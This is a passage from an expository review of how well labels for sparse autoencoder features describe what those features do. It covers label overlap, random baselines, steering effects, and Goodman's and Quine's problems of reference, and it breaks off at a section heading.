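McCann expresses the overlap in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities. Picking out one of N features takes log₂ N bits. If n features share a label, someone who knows the label still needs log₂ n bits to find the right one. The information that the labels provide is the total minus the average of what remains:

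information = log₂ N − Σ (nₐ/N) × log₂ nₐ

Here nₐ is the number of features with label a, and the sum runs over all the labels. In a set of eight features, four might have the label "plural nouns", two "verbs" and two "dates". Picking out one of the eight takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Once the label is known, picking out the feature takes another (4/8 × 2) + (2/8 × 1) + (2/8 × 1) = 1.5 bits on average, so the labels provide 1.5 of the 3 bits.

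Identifying one of the 722 features takes 9.50 bits, and the labels provide 6.65, or 70%. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features. The label "plural nouns" alone accounts for almost a third of that remainder. Even if the annotators had used all 235 labels equally often, the labels would have provided at most log₂ 235, or 7.88 bits. Identifying one feature in a dictionary of a million takes about 20 bits, so a small stock of short phrases would leave far more uncertainty.

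### Where the hand-written labels came from

McCann's labels come from the project behind *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025), and this probably inflates the overlap. Marks and colleagues looked for the features that most affect particular outputs, then labeled them. In one set of experiments, the model had to choose between verb forms such as "has" and "have" after a singular or plural subject. In another, a classifier meant to identify people's professions from their biographies had learned to rely on gender.

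Features chosen this way will mostly concern number and gender. McCann's fifteen most common labels all concern these and cover 326 of the 722 features. A random sample from the same dictionaries would almost certainly overlap less. McCann partly acknowledges this, attributing the greater overlap in Gemma largely to how many of its features come from the same conceptual area.

The count also pools features from different dictionaries. Marks and colleagues used a separate autoencoder for each component of each layer, and the "plural nouns" features come from 18 combinations of layer and component. Some of this overlap is harmless, because anyone who looks up a feature knows which dictionary it belongs to, and several layers may each need to represent whether a noun is plural. But all ten features labeled "she" come from a single combination of layer and component, as do all nine labeled "he",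 so knowing the location doesn't always distinguish features that share a label.

McCann's subtotals don't add up either. McCann reports 470 features from Gemma and 277 from Pythia, with one duplicate, which makes 746, not 722. The numbers of features with shared and unshared labels (593 and 129) add up to 722, so the mistake is probably in the subtotals or in the account of how McCann removed duplicates. A difference of 24 features would not change the overall result.

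Counting only identical labels can also miss overlap. "Promotes plural verbs", "predicts plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms" count as three different labels. But the annotators also added notes to 70 features, and these sometimes distinguish features with the same label. Some "plural nouns" features have notes about algebra, scientific texts or multiple languages, and McCann's count does not include these notes.

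McCann expects labels written by language models to overlap at least as much, but has not measured this. These labels are often longer, so they are less likely to match word for word even when they mean the same thing. A fair comparison would have to match labels by meaning.

Features that share a label don't always need to be told apart. Marks and colleagues examined 67 features that influenced the biography classifier built on Pythia and switched off the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession, many of them related to gender. The classifier's accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. Its answers matched the person's gender 54.0% of the time, down from 87.4% and close to the 50% expected by chance. Switching off the same number of random features changed almost nothing. The researchers only had to recognize which features were irrelevant, not how one gender feature differed from another.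 But an auditor choosing one of several "deception" features to use as an alarm does need to know how they differ.

### Testing whether a label singles out its feature

McCann proves that two features get the same detection score if they have the same label and fire on the same test texts. As McCann acknowledges, this follows directly from the definition. Suppose instead that two features are both labeled "plural nouns", but one fires on all plural nouns and the other only on plural nouns in algebra. The label is too broad for the second feature. Testing it on texts about other subjects that contain plural nouns would reveal this, but ordinary detection tests seldom include enough of these texts.

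A strict enough test would therefore remove much of the problem. Under Huang and colleagues' definition, a label explains a feature only if the feature fires on exactly the texts the label covers. The same label could explain two features only if they fired on exactly the same texts. No description of their inputs could then tell them apart, so a researcher would have to look at their effects.

McCann's proposed test, discrimination scoring, compares a feature with its closest neighbors, the k other features that fire on the most similar sets of texts. For each neighbor, the test builds pairs of texts, with one text on which only the tested feature fires and one on which only the neighbor fires. A judge who sees the tested feature's label estimates how likely that feature is to fire on each text. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the higher estimate to the text on which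 the tested feature fires, averaged over the neighbors. With eight neighbors and four pairs for each, the judge rates 64 texts per feature.

For the algebra feature, one pair might be "the polynomials" and "the dogs". Both contain plural nouns, so the label "plural nouns" gives the judge no reason to prefer either, and the score should be about 0.5. The label "plural nouns in algebra" would let the judge choose correctly. McCann's formula counts a tie as a wrong answer, so a judge who rated the two texts equally would push the score below 0.5.

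McCann has not run this test, so we don't know how existing labels would score. The test closely resembles the hard counterexamples in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. McCann also suggests a correction that takes less work, which is to divide a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. A "plural nouns" feature with a score of 0.95 would drop to 0.009. This correction is too crude to measure quality well, since a labeler could avoid the penalty by adding an irrelevant word to each label.

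### Good scores from models with random weights

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input. They start out random, and training adjusts them. If label scores reflected what a model had learned, they should be much lower for a model whose weights are still random.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. These models share the transformer design of most current language models. The researchers trained autoencoders on each trained model and on three random versions of it. The first version was the model before training. For the second, they replaced every trained weight with random numbers, keeping the mean and variance of each set of weights. For the third, they did the same but kept the trained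 vectors that represent tokens at the input and output.

They also built a control that should make labeling impossible. They kept the trained model but replaced each token with a new random vector every time it appeared, so the word "coffee" would enter the model as a different vector each time.

Llama 3.1 70B labeled 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder and judged the labels by fuzzing. The score Heap and colleagues report is the chance that the judge rates a correctly marked text above a wrongly marked one, so guessing scores 0.5. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. In smaller models, the random versions scored lower than the trained one. This fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that label scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

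Several other common measures had the same weakness. The autoencoders' reconstructions of the random models' activations were generally closer in quality to those for the trained model than to those for the control.

### Structure that comes from the input

One reply is that a model with random weights still carries much information about its input. Each token has its own vector, and even random layers transform that vector fairly consistently. A feature can therefore fire on "coffee" in a model that has learned nothing about coffee, and the label "the word coffee" would be accurate. The control breaks the link between a token and its vector, which explains why its labels fail.

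Heap and colleagues give a simple mathematical version of the argument. Suppose an activation vector x is a combination of a few sparse features plus some noise:

x = Dz + noise

Here z lists how strongly each feature is present, and D holds the features' directions. Multiplying x by a matrix of random weights W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The list z has not changed, so the same features are present at the same strengths, but they now point in new directions, given by WD. An autoencoder may therefore still find them. Real layers also apply nonlinear functions, which this equation leaves out. In small experiments, random networks with such functions made their inputs look sparser, even when the inputs were pure noise. Heap and colleagues don't know whether this effect or the structure already in the text matters more in language models.

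The labels for a random model can be true, so a true label does not show that the model learned the concept in training.

One of their measures, the entropy of each feature's activity over different tokens, did separate trained models from random ones. It measures how widely the activity is spread. A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, while one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if later features represent more abstract properties. In random models, entropy tended to be lower and did not rise in this way. The random models' features mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens, which makes these features easy to label.

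The control also had high entropy, so widely spread activity alone is not a sign of learning. But its labels scored no better than guessing, so an accurate label for a feature that responds to many different words is better evidence of learning than a high score alone. The study covers only one family of models and one labeler, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained models.

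### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the model trained and made part of the autoencoder random. They compared ordinary autoencoders, in which training adjusts both the encoder and the decoder, with three restricted versions, mainly on one layer of Gemma 2 2B:

- With a frozen decoder, the features' directions stay at random values while the encoder learns.
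- With a frozen encoder, random weights determine which inputs suit each feature, and training adjusts only the firing thresholds and the decoder.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which means staying within about 37 degrees of it.

GPT-4o-mini labeled 200 features from each autoencoder, then used each label to distinguish 50 texts on which the feature fired from 50 random ones on which it didn't. For one common design, accuracy averaged 0.90 with full training and 0.88 with a soft-frozen decoder (the abstract gives 0.87). One label from the restricted versions was "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals", which sounds like something a model would have to learn.

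The team also used three other measures. Reconstruction is the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces. Probing measures how accurately a simple classifier can recognize a concept, such as the sentiment of a text, from only one or five features, where guessing scores 0.5. Editing tests whether changing feature values alters one fact and leaves others alone. For example, after researchers replace some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", the model should place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The table gives the results for the same design.

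| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing, one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing, five features | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say their restricted autoencoders match fully trained ones. The figures in their abstract are the best restricted version's score on each measure, with 0.69 for probing coming from the frozen decoder and 0.73 for editing from the soft-frozen one. No single version matched full training on every measure. Across 30 comparisons in two models, full training was significantly better every time on reconstruction, 21 times on probing and 20 times on editing. Still, several of the gaps are small considering that the restricted autoencoders are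 partly random. The team suggests that among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, which would raise probing scores.

### How random the baselines are

A label score depends only on when a feature fires, which the encoder in the soft-frozen version could still learn. This helps explain why the interpretability scores were close, at 0.88 against 0.90.

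The directions in that version are also less random than the name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has essentially no chance of matching any given true feature, but they require a similarity of 0.8 for a match, so training could still produce a substantial partial match.

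The frozen encoder is a better test of label scores, because random weights largely determine what its features respond to. Only about 30% of these features scored above 0.7, so the scores did distinguish learned features from mostly random ones, at least on average. But 30% of a dictionary of 73,728 features is about 22,000, so someone browsing it would find plenty of convincing labels, much as annotators found patterns in random directions in BERT.

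Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether autoencoders recover the right features when the true features are known. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. All four autoencoder designs reproduced about 71% of the variation. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and nearly all the features they recovered were among the most common. The fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found the right features. But this test may be harder than real activations, because it has one active feature for every five dimensions, compared with about one for every fourteen in the Gemma autoencoders in the table.

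### Measures based on human annotations

Korznikov and colleagues criticize the usual measures, not sparse autoencoders as such. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, propose measures that do distinguish trained autoencoders from untrained ones, at least for images. They used image sets that people had already annotated, one with attributes of birds and another with objects in everyday scenes. For each annotated concept, they searched for the feature, or group of up to three features, whose firing best matched the annotations, and scored the match with F1.

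A feature can match an annotation by coincidence, for example if birds with spotted breasts often appear against the same background. Klotz and colleagues therefore made pairs of images that differ in only one respect. An image-editing model changed a bird's breast from solid to spotted, say, or removed all the umbrellas from a street scene. The researchers then checked whether the matched features responded to the change:

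score = (average change in firing for the added concept) − (average change in firing for the removed concept)

If the features matched to "spotted" switch on in 60% of pairs and those matched to "solid" switch off in 30%, the score is 0.6 − (−0.3) = 0.9. For the street scenes, where nothing is added, the score uses only the second term.

Both scores fell clearly when the researchers replaced the trained autoencoders with an untrained one or with random activations. The score from edited images fell almost to zero. Three existing measures were less reliable. One hardly changed, one did not separate the groups on the bird images, and one gave the untrained autoencoder a higher score than the trained ones.

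The two new scores did not always agree. For one design on the bird images, matches to the annotations improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, but the score on the edited images peaked early and then fell sharply, so some of the extra matches were probably coincidences. Untrained autoencoders also matched more annotations as their dictionaries grew, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the untrained score when they compare dictionaries of different sizes.

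These results only partly answer the two studies of random baselines. Klotz and colleagues' untrained autoencoder had random weights throughout, which makes it easier to detect than one with a trained encoder and a soft-frozen decoder. The image models beneath it were fully trained, so the experiment doesn't repeat Heap and colleagues' test either. The method also starts from a concept and looks for matching features, while an auditor usually starts from a feature and its label. To check an "umbrellas" label in the same way, the auditor could remove the umbrellas from a set of images and see whether the feature stops firing. That would be harder for a concept such as deception, because removing it from a text changes much else.

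## When the label fits the inputs but not the effects

An auditor who finds that a "deception" feature fires on deceptive text may want to turn it down to make the model more honest. Whether that works depends on how the feature affects the model's output, and a labeler who has seen only the inputs that make the feature fire has no direct evidence of that effect.

A feature's inputs and effects can differ because the encoder determines when it fires, while its decoder direction and the model's later layers determine how turning it up or down changes the output. For example, a feature might fire on "peanut butter and" because "jelly" usually comes next. The label "peanut butter" would then fit its inputs, but "jelly" would better describe its effect.

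### Input features and output features

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured how often a feature's inputs and effects match. They first turned each feature's decoder direction into a list of tokens. A language model's last step converts its final activation vector into one score per token, called a logit, and tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next. The researchers applied this step directly to the decoder direction, a technique called the logit lens, and kept the 20 tokens with the highest logits.

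A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. Its output score is how much more likely the top-ranked token on the list becomes when the feature is turned up while the model reads "In my experience," a neutral opening.

One feature in an early layer of Gemma 2 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Turning it up moderately had no visible effect on the topic, but turning it up further made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in a later layer has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Turning it up made the model write about a girl whose hair was a mess, and "hair" is at the top of the feature's list.

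Few of the 6,800 features sampled from two Gemma models scored high on both measures. Input scores were highest in the early layers and output scores in the last third of the model, while both were low in the middle. A low input score means only that a feature's inputs differ from the tokens it promotes, and those inputs may still be clear.

Arad and colleagues then used the output score to choose features for steering. On AxBench, a set of steering tests, dropping features with an output score below 0.1 raised the average result from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. Their abstract reports a two- to threefold improvement, but that is relative to AxBench's own, lower figures for SAE steering. The filter works by discarding features, so it can't help someone whose only feature for a concept has a low output score.

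### Steering Claude 3 Sonnet on bias and politics

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early test of whether labels predict effects. The researchers chose 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet, most with labels about social bias or politics, and steered each one at strengths from −20 to 20. The model kept most of its accuracy on general knowledge questions between −5 and 5, but lost it sharply beyond that range. The results below come from strengths between −5 and 5.

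Several features had roughly the effects their labels suggest. Turning up one labeled "pro-life and anti-abortion stance" raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, and turning up one for left-wing ideologies lowered it by 47%. The neutrality and multiple perspectives features both reduced bias scores in all nine categories of BBQ, a set of questions that tests for social bias. At a strength of 5, the multiple perspectives feature lowered age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7% without reducing the model's accuracy. The neutrality feature reduced accuracy slightly.

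Other effects were harder to predict. A feature labeled "gender bias awareness" activates on discussions of gender bias, but turning it up raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. The anti-abortion feature raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the immigration feature changed them by only 3.9%.

The gender result may arise because the label names a topic without specifying whether the feature makes answers more or less biased. In the *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, Durmus and colleagues (2024) give an example of the model completing the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, it offered several completions, some with "she" and one with "he". At a steering strength of 5, it used only "she", then explained that nursing has historically been a female-dominated profession. The model was discussing gender bias, but a test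 that counts stereotyped answers would still count this one.

The appendix also makes the immigration result less surprising. The immigration feature's full label concerns foreigners taking jobs from native workers, which is much narrower than opposition to immigration. The model's opinions on abortion and immigration also moved together without steering. When a prompt told it to hold generally pro-abortion-rights views, it chose 16.3% of the anti-immigration answers, compared with 51.5% for generally anti-abortion views. The anti-abortion label could therefore be accurate even though the feature affects both subjects. However, a prompt for *strongly* pro-abortion-rights views gave 40.9%, so the link is not consistent.

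Anthropic concluded that the contexts in which a feature fires need not match its effect on the output. The study covered 29 features out of millions. It estimated each answer from ten samples, so small differences such as the 3.9% may be noise.

### Labels written from effects

A labeler can also base a label on how the feature affects the model's output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of doing this in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*.

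VocabProj applies the logit lens to the feature's direction and gives a labeling model the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest. TokenChange runs 32 random passages through the model, first normally and then with the feature held at a high value, and averages the change in each token's logit. It then gives the labeling model the 20 tokens with the highest average change and the 20 with the lowest. Both methods take much less computation than searching a large collection of text for activating examples.

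The researchers then tested each label in two ways. To test it against the feature's inputs, they had Gemini 1.5 Pro write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the average activation was higher on the first five. To test it against the feature's effects, they steered the feature and two random features, producing 12 texts for each. A judge model had to pick the set that matched the label, and would be right a third of the time by guessing.

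Across about 12,000 neurons and SAE features in four models, labels based on inputs generally did better on the input test and labels based on effects did better on the output test, often by wide margins. Combining the two kinds of evidence usually worked best, and for Gemma 2 it improved on the best single method by 6% to 10% on both tests. Even the best labels passed the output test only about 66% of the time for features in the main stream of activations between layers, and 45% to 50% of the time for features inside a layer's MLP, the part that processes each token separately.

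It is useful to examine both a feature's inputs and its effects. For example, one feature fires on text about business and competition and promotes words about war. Together these suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 Gemma features, using only labels that had passed both tests. In 41% of cases the labels were similar. In 23% they described different aspects that made sense together, as in the "trade war" case, and in another 23% the label from effects was a broader version of the label from inputs. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. The two labels might well match less often for features whose labels failed a test.

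Labels based on a feature's effects can even describe features that never fired in the available data. The researchers built prompts from the tokens linked to such features and got 62% of those in the main stream to fire, but only 9% of those in the MLP layers. In most of these cases the prompt was just a start-of-text marker and one other token, so we learn little about when the feature would fire in ordinary writing.

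Both methods describe a feature's effects using tokens from the model's vocabulary, so they may struggle with a feature that tracks a word's position in a text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also did not separate the concepts a feature promotes from those it suppresses, a distinction that is important for steering a model with the feature.

### Reading a feature's role from the weights

Some features mainly affect how later layers gather information, and a list of the words they promote would miss this. Transformers move information between tokens through attention. Each token produces a query and a key, and the better one token's query matches another's key, the more information the first takes from the second. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, analyzed features without using any text. They multiplied each feature's decoder direction by the next layer's query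 and key weights to see whether the feature would change these matches, and they also compared features directly with the model's input and output vocabularies.

A feature counted as semantic if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and similar vectors, and if its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. About 24% of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B qualified when measured against the output vocabulary. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share measured against the output vocabulary rose from almost zero in the first layers to over half in the last. When measured against the input vocabulary, Llama had many semantic features in its early layers and almost none after the first third of the model.

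The percentages depend on cutoffs that the researchers set using a single layer, although the pattern across layers mostly held when they changed the cutoffs. The spelling criterion is also strict. A feature that promotes "Batman" and "Deadpool" would probably fail it, though a person could easily name what they have in common.

To test these predictions, Liu and Deng switched features off on the text where each fired most strongly. They compared each one with a feature that fired at the same position but lacked the predicted role. Switching off a semantic feature changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, versus 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features. For features that the weights linked to attention, the typical effect on the predicted attention pattern was at least nine times the comparison feature's, and often far more.

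A label such as "citation numbers" could be accurate for one of these attention features and still leave out its main effect, which is to make other tokens receive information from the numbers. The analysis covers only the next layer, so it can't show what happens to that information afterward.

### Whether a feature's association with a behavior predicts its effect

Researchers who want to change a behavior often rank features by how closely each feature's activity tracks that behavior. Like a label based on inputs, this ranking comes from observing the model without changing it. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested whether such a ranking predicts the result of an intervention.

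In one example, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature that a discovery method had ranked first barely changed that probability. Switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the edit to the activations was much smaller.

Suppose two features always fire together at the same strength, but the output depends only on the second. The first feature's activity predicts the output perfectly, yet steering it doesn't change the output. More text of the same kind won't reveal the difference, because the two features will still fire together. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that ordinary runs of a model don't determine the effect of pushing its activations in a direction in which they never varied during those runs.

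The model's gradient supplies the missing information. It gives the rate at which the output changes as each activation changes. If F is the logarithm of the answer's probability, H the activations and Δ the edit, then

effect of the edit ≈ average of Δ · ∇F(H)

where the dot multiplies matching entries and adds them up. Guo and colleagues tested this estimate on four models, with tasks such as naming capitals and subtracting numbers. When switching off a feature had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91% to 97% of cases. Predictions from a linear fit between the feature's activity and the output were right in 17% to 35%.

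The second figure is worse than a coin toss partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. The linear fit used only the final token, but many features that affected the answer fired only on earlier tokens. The gradient was also better at choosing features. In 28 comparisons, it ranked the feature with the largest steering effect first 16 times, while the discovery method did so three times.

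*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found, across several steering methods and tasks, that the features with the strongest statistical association were not the best to steer. But the gradient describes only small changes. When Guo and colleagues steered features at five times their highest observed activation, the real effect usually differed from the gradient's estimate by more than half.

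A good detector can even have the opposite effect from the one its label suggests. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) studied directions in the attention heads of three models. Each direction was the average activation on texts with a concept minus the average on texts without it. Some of these directions separated the two groups well, but adding them consistently made the concept less common in the output.

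Adding one of these inverted directions also made later attention heads respond as if the concept were absent, so the researchers could spot such directions without generating text. Reversing them improved an established steering method in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%. The directions were not SAE features, so we don't know how often turning up an SAE feature labeled "honesty" would make a model less honest.

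### Forecasting side effects

Steering a feature can also have different effects in different contexts, or disturb unrelated features. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tried to forecast this for 300 features in each of four models. The forecasts used properties other than labels, such as how close a feature's direction is to others in the dictionary, which features fire with it, and how strongly it affects the logits.

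Duan measured two outcomes, consistency and spread. Consistency is how similar a feature's effect on the logits in one context is to its average effect, where 1 means the effects always lie along the same line. Spread is the number of later features that shift noticeably, relative to the size of the effect on the output. In all four models, the forecasts were more accurate than forecasts based only on how often a feature fires.

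Duan then ranked features the forecasting model had not seen and steered the best- and worst-ranked on new text, with 25 to 32 features in each group. An asterisk marks a difference that was statistically significant before correction for multiple tests.

| Model | Consistency, best against worst | Spread, best against worst |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 against 0.538* | 3.49 against 4.01* |
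| Pythia 70M | 0.879 against 0.803* | 0.68 against 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 against 0.214 | 0.433 against 0.450* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 against 0.212 | 0.209 against 0.281* |

The forecasts helped with both outcomes only in GPT-2, and the most useful property differed between models. In Gemma and Llama, even the features with the best forecasts had a consistency of only about 0.2, so a description of a feature's effect in one context may not hold in another. A consistent effect may also be unrelated to the feature's label, and this study did not examine whether the two matched.

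### What successful steering establishes

When Ronge and colleagues increased the strength of a "coffee" feature in Llama, the model wrote about coffee. This shows that adding the feature's direction at a given layer and strength makes text about coffee more likely. For someone who only wants to steer the model, that is better evidence than any list of activating examples. But other explanations would also fit the result, so it doesn't establish that the feature *means* coffee.

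The feature may simply promote the word "coffee". It may instead make the later layers respond as if someone had just mentioned coffee, much as turning up the "primary" feature made the model continue with "school". Steering the model while it writes in Japanese would help test the first possibility, because a feature that only promotes an English word should insert that word into the Japanese text.

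The model also may not use the feature this way in ordinary text. Steering can push activations to values they never normally reach, and Anthropic warned that this may produce unnatural internal states. Liu and Deng switched a feature off where it normally fires, which is better evidence of what it usually contributes. Huang and colleagues swapped in activations recorded from another text, which also stays closer to normal values.

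Another difficulty is that different directions can have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a short argument for this. For small changes, adding a direction v changes the logits by about Jv, where J is a matrix that records how the logits respond to each activation. If the logits don't respond to some other direction v₀, then Jv₀ = 0 and

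J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

Steering with v + v₀ therefore gives the same output as steering with v, so we can't tell from a successful result which of the two vectors the model uses to represent the concept.

Their experiments support this less strongly than they suggest. They added random perpendicular directions to steering vectors for traits such as politeness and formality, in two models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. This had a negligible effect on the output (an average Cohen's d of 0.12 to 0.13), but each added direction had a length of only 1, which may be small compared with the original vector. They also found that two vectors for sentiment had similar effects even though they pointed in largely opposite directions (a cosine similarity of −0.54). Very different directions may steer equally well, or neither vector may have changed the sentiment much.

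Random directions can also sometimes steer a model. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) reports that they rarely worked at a fixed strength but did much better when the strength varied with the context. They still did worse on average than directions found by training, and they did not reliably detect the concept. Much of the information about the concept may then lie in the rule that sets the strength.

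A label like "coffee" needs more than one kind of test to support it. Besides running the usual tests on held-out inputs, researchers should check that turning the feature up makes the model write more about coffee than turning up unrelated features does, and that switching it off where it normally fires makes the model write less about coffee. A feature that only makes the word "coffee" more likely would still pass if every test used English text containing that word, so the choice of texts matters as much as the number of tests.

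A failed steering attempt is also hard to interpret. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) examined five groups of factual concepts in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The layer represented the concepts, but not in a form that the model's final step could read directly, and steering had no effect. An auditor who amplifies a "deception" feature and sees no change therefore can't conclude that the layer doesn't represent deception.

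## Whether human words can name what a model has learned

Better examples and stricter tests help a labeler choose among the words people already have, but they can't help much if none of those words fits. The argument that this happens often has three premises:

- Models and people divide the world into different categories.
- Labelers, whether people or language models, can only use existing words.
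- Any finite set of examples fits many different concepts.

If all three are true, a label is only the existing term that best fits the examples someone inspected. The feature may respond to something else that happens to overlap with that term's meaning in those examples.

Each premise is open to objection. Models learn from text and pictures that people made, so their categories may end up close to ours. Labelers can combine existing words to describe things that no single word names. Most of the concepts that fit a set of examples are so contrived that a labeler can reasonably ignore them, and new examples can rule out others. The conclusion also doesn't establish how much the nearest word differs from the concept, and a difference that appears only in rare texts may not matter.

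### An invented example

In an invented example, a feature responds to things that people peel or unwrap, and a researcher runs the model on twenty items. The feature fires most strongly on "orange", "tangerine", "banana", "lychee" and "mango". It fires more weakly on "boiled egg", "onion", "garlic", "parcel" and "sticker". It doesn't fire on "strawberry", "grape", "cherry", "blueberry", "bread", "rice", "soup", "spoon", "brick" or "river".

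The labeler sees the five strongest examples and, for contrast, "bread", "rice" and "spoon". It considers the words "citrus", "fruit" and "food". The table gives each word's F1 score.

| Candidate word | Eight items shown | Other twelve items | All twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| citrus | 0.57 | 0 | 0.33 |
| fruit | 1.00 | 0 | 0.53 |
| food | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.64 |

"Fruit" fits the eight items perfectly, but it also covers four of the other twelve, all of them fruits that people eat whole, and the feature fires on none of these. A labeler who saw all twenty items would switch to "food", but the feature doesn't fire on 7 of the 15 items that "food" covers. The extra examples change which word fits best, but they don't lead the labeler to the concept.

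The phrase "things people peel or unwrap" fits all twenty items, so human language can express this concept. But "things whose outer layer people throw away" fits them all too. A walnut would fit only the second description, because people crack its shell instead of peeling it. Someone could then invent another pair of descriptions that agree on all twenty-one items.

### Goodman's "grue"

The philosopher Nelson Goodman, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, a book based on lectures he gave in 1953, showed how general this problem is. Suppose that every emerald anyone has examined before some time t is green. Goodman invented the word "grue", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* defines as follows:

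x is grue if x is examined before t and green, or is not examined before t and blue

Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence equally supports the hypotheses that all emeralds are green and that all emeralds are grue. Yet an emerald first examined after t will be green under the first hypothesis and blue under the second. As Goodman put it, "Regularities are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere," so it is not enough to say that good predictions follow past regularities.

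Rejecting "grue" because its definition mentions a time makes sense only if we start with "green" and "blue". Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up using "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise", and would find our word the odd one. Goodman's own solution was to prefer words that are well entrenched, meaning that people have already used them in many predictions. This favors "green", since people have almost never used "grue" to predict anything.

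Entrenchment explains why nobody would label a feature "coffee in web text, and tea everywhere else", even if that fit every example. But entrenchment depends on how people have used words, and a feature's boundaries need not follow that use. Some real features have boundaries much like grue's. The best description of one Gemma feature is "starts with S, except for 'short' and some other words". The strongest examples for neuron 221 in BERT were questions about songs, from Quora, and dated events, from Wikipedia.

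### Quine's "gavagai"

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagined a linguist translating an unknown language without an interpreter. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. The linguist then asks "Gavagai?" in many situations and notes when the speaker agrees. Suppose the speaker agrees in exactly the situations where an English speaker would agree to "Rabbit?"

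The word "gavagai" might still refer to something other than rabbits, such as brief stages in a rabbit's life, parts still attached to a rabbit, the single scattered object that all rabbits make up, or rabbithood. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage of a rabbit and at a part of one. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one. But asking that requires knowing which of the speaker's expressions means "the same", and the linguist could translate that expression differently to fit each possible meaning of "gavagai".

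Goodman's two hypotheses make different predictions about some future emerald, so we can eventually decide between them by waiting. Waiting won't help with Quine's translations, because they all fit every situation in which a speaker would say "Gavagai". Quine's problem also arises for a feature when two descriptions cover exactly the same texts. If a feature fires on every mention of a rabbit, it might represent the animal, the word, or the likelihood that the text will soon mention fur, and we can't determine which from a list of the texts.

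Researchers who study models can use a kind of evidence that Quine ruled out. He thought it would be wrong to look inside the speaker's head even if we could, because he wanted the meaning a whole community shares. In a model, researchers can switch the feature off and see whether later layers lose information about the animal or only about the word.

Philosophers also dispute Quine's argument. Williams (2008), in *Gavagai again*, cites both counterexamples proposed by Evans and Fodor and attempts by Wright and others to repair the argument. One objection is based on how words combine. A brown rabbit with a white foot has a white part but isn't a white rabbit, so whether speakers agree to "white gavagai" when they see one should help show whether "gavagai" means "rabbit" or "rabbit part". Quine could reply that the word for "white" can be reinterpreted too.

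### Natural kinds, simplicity and further tests

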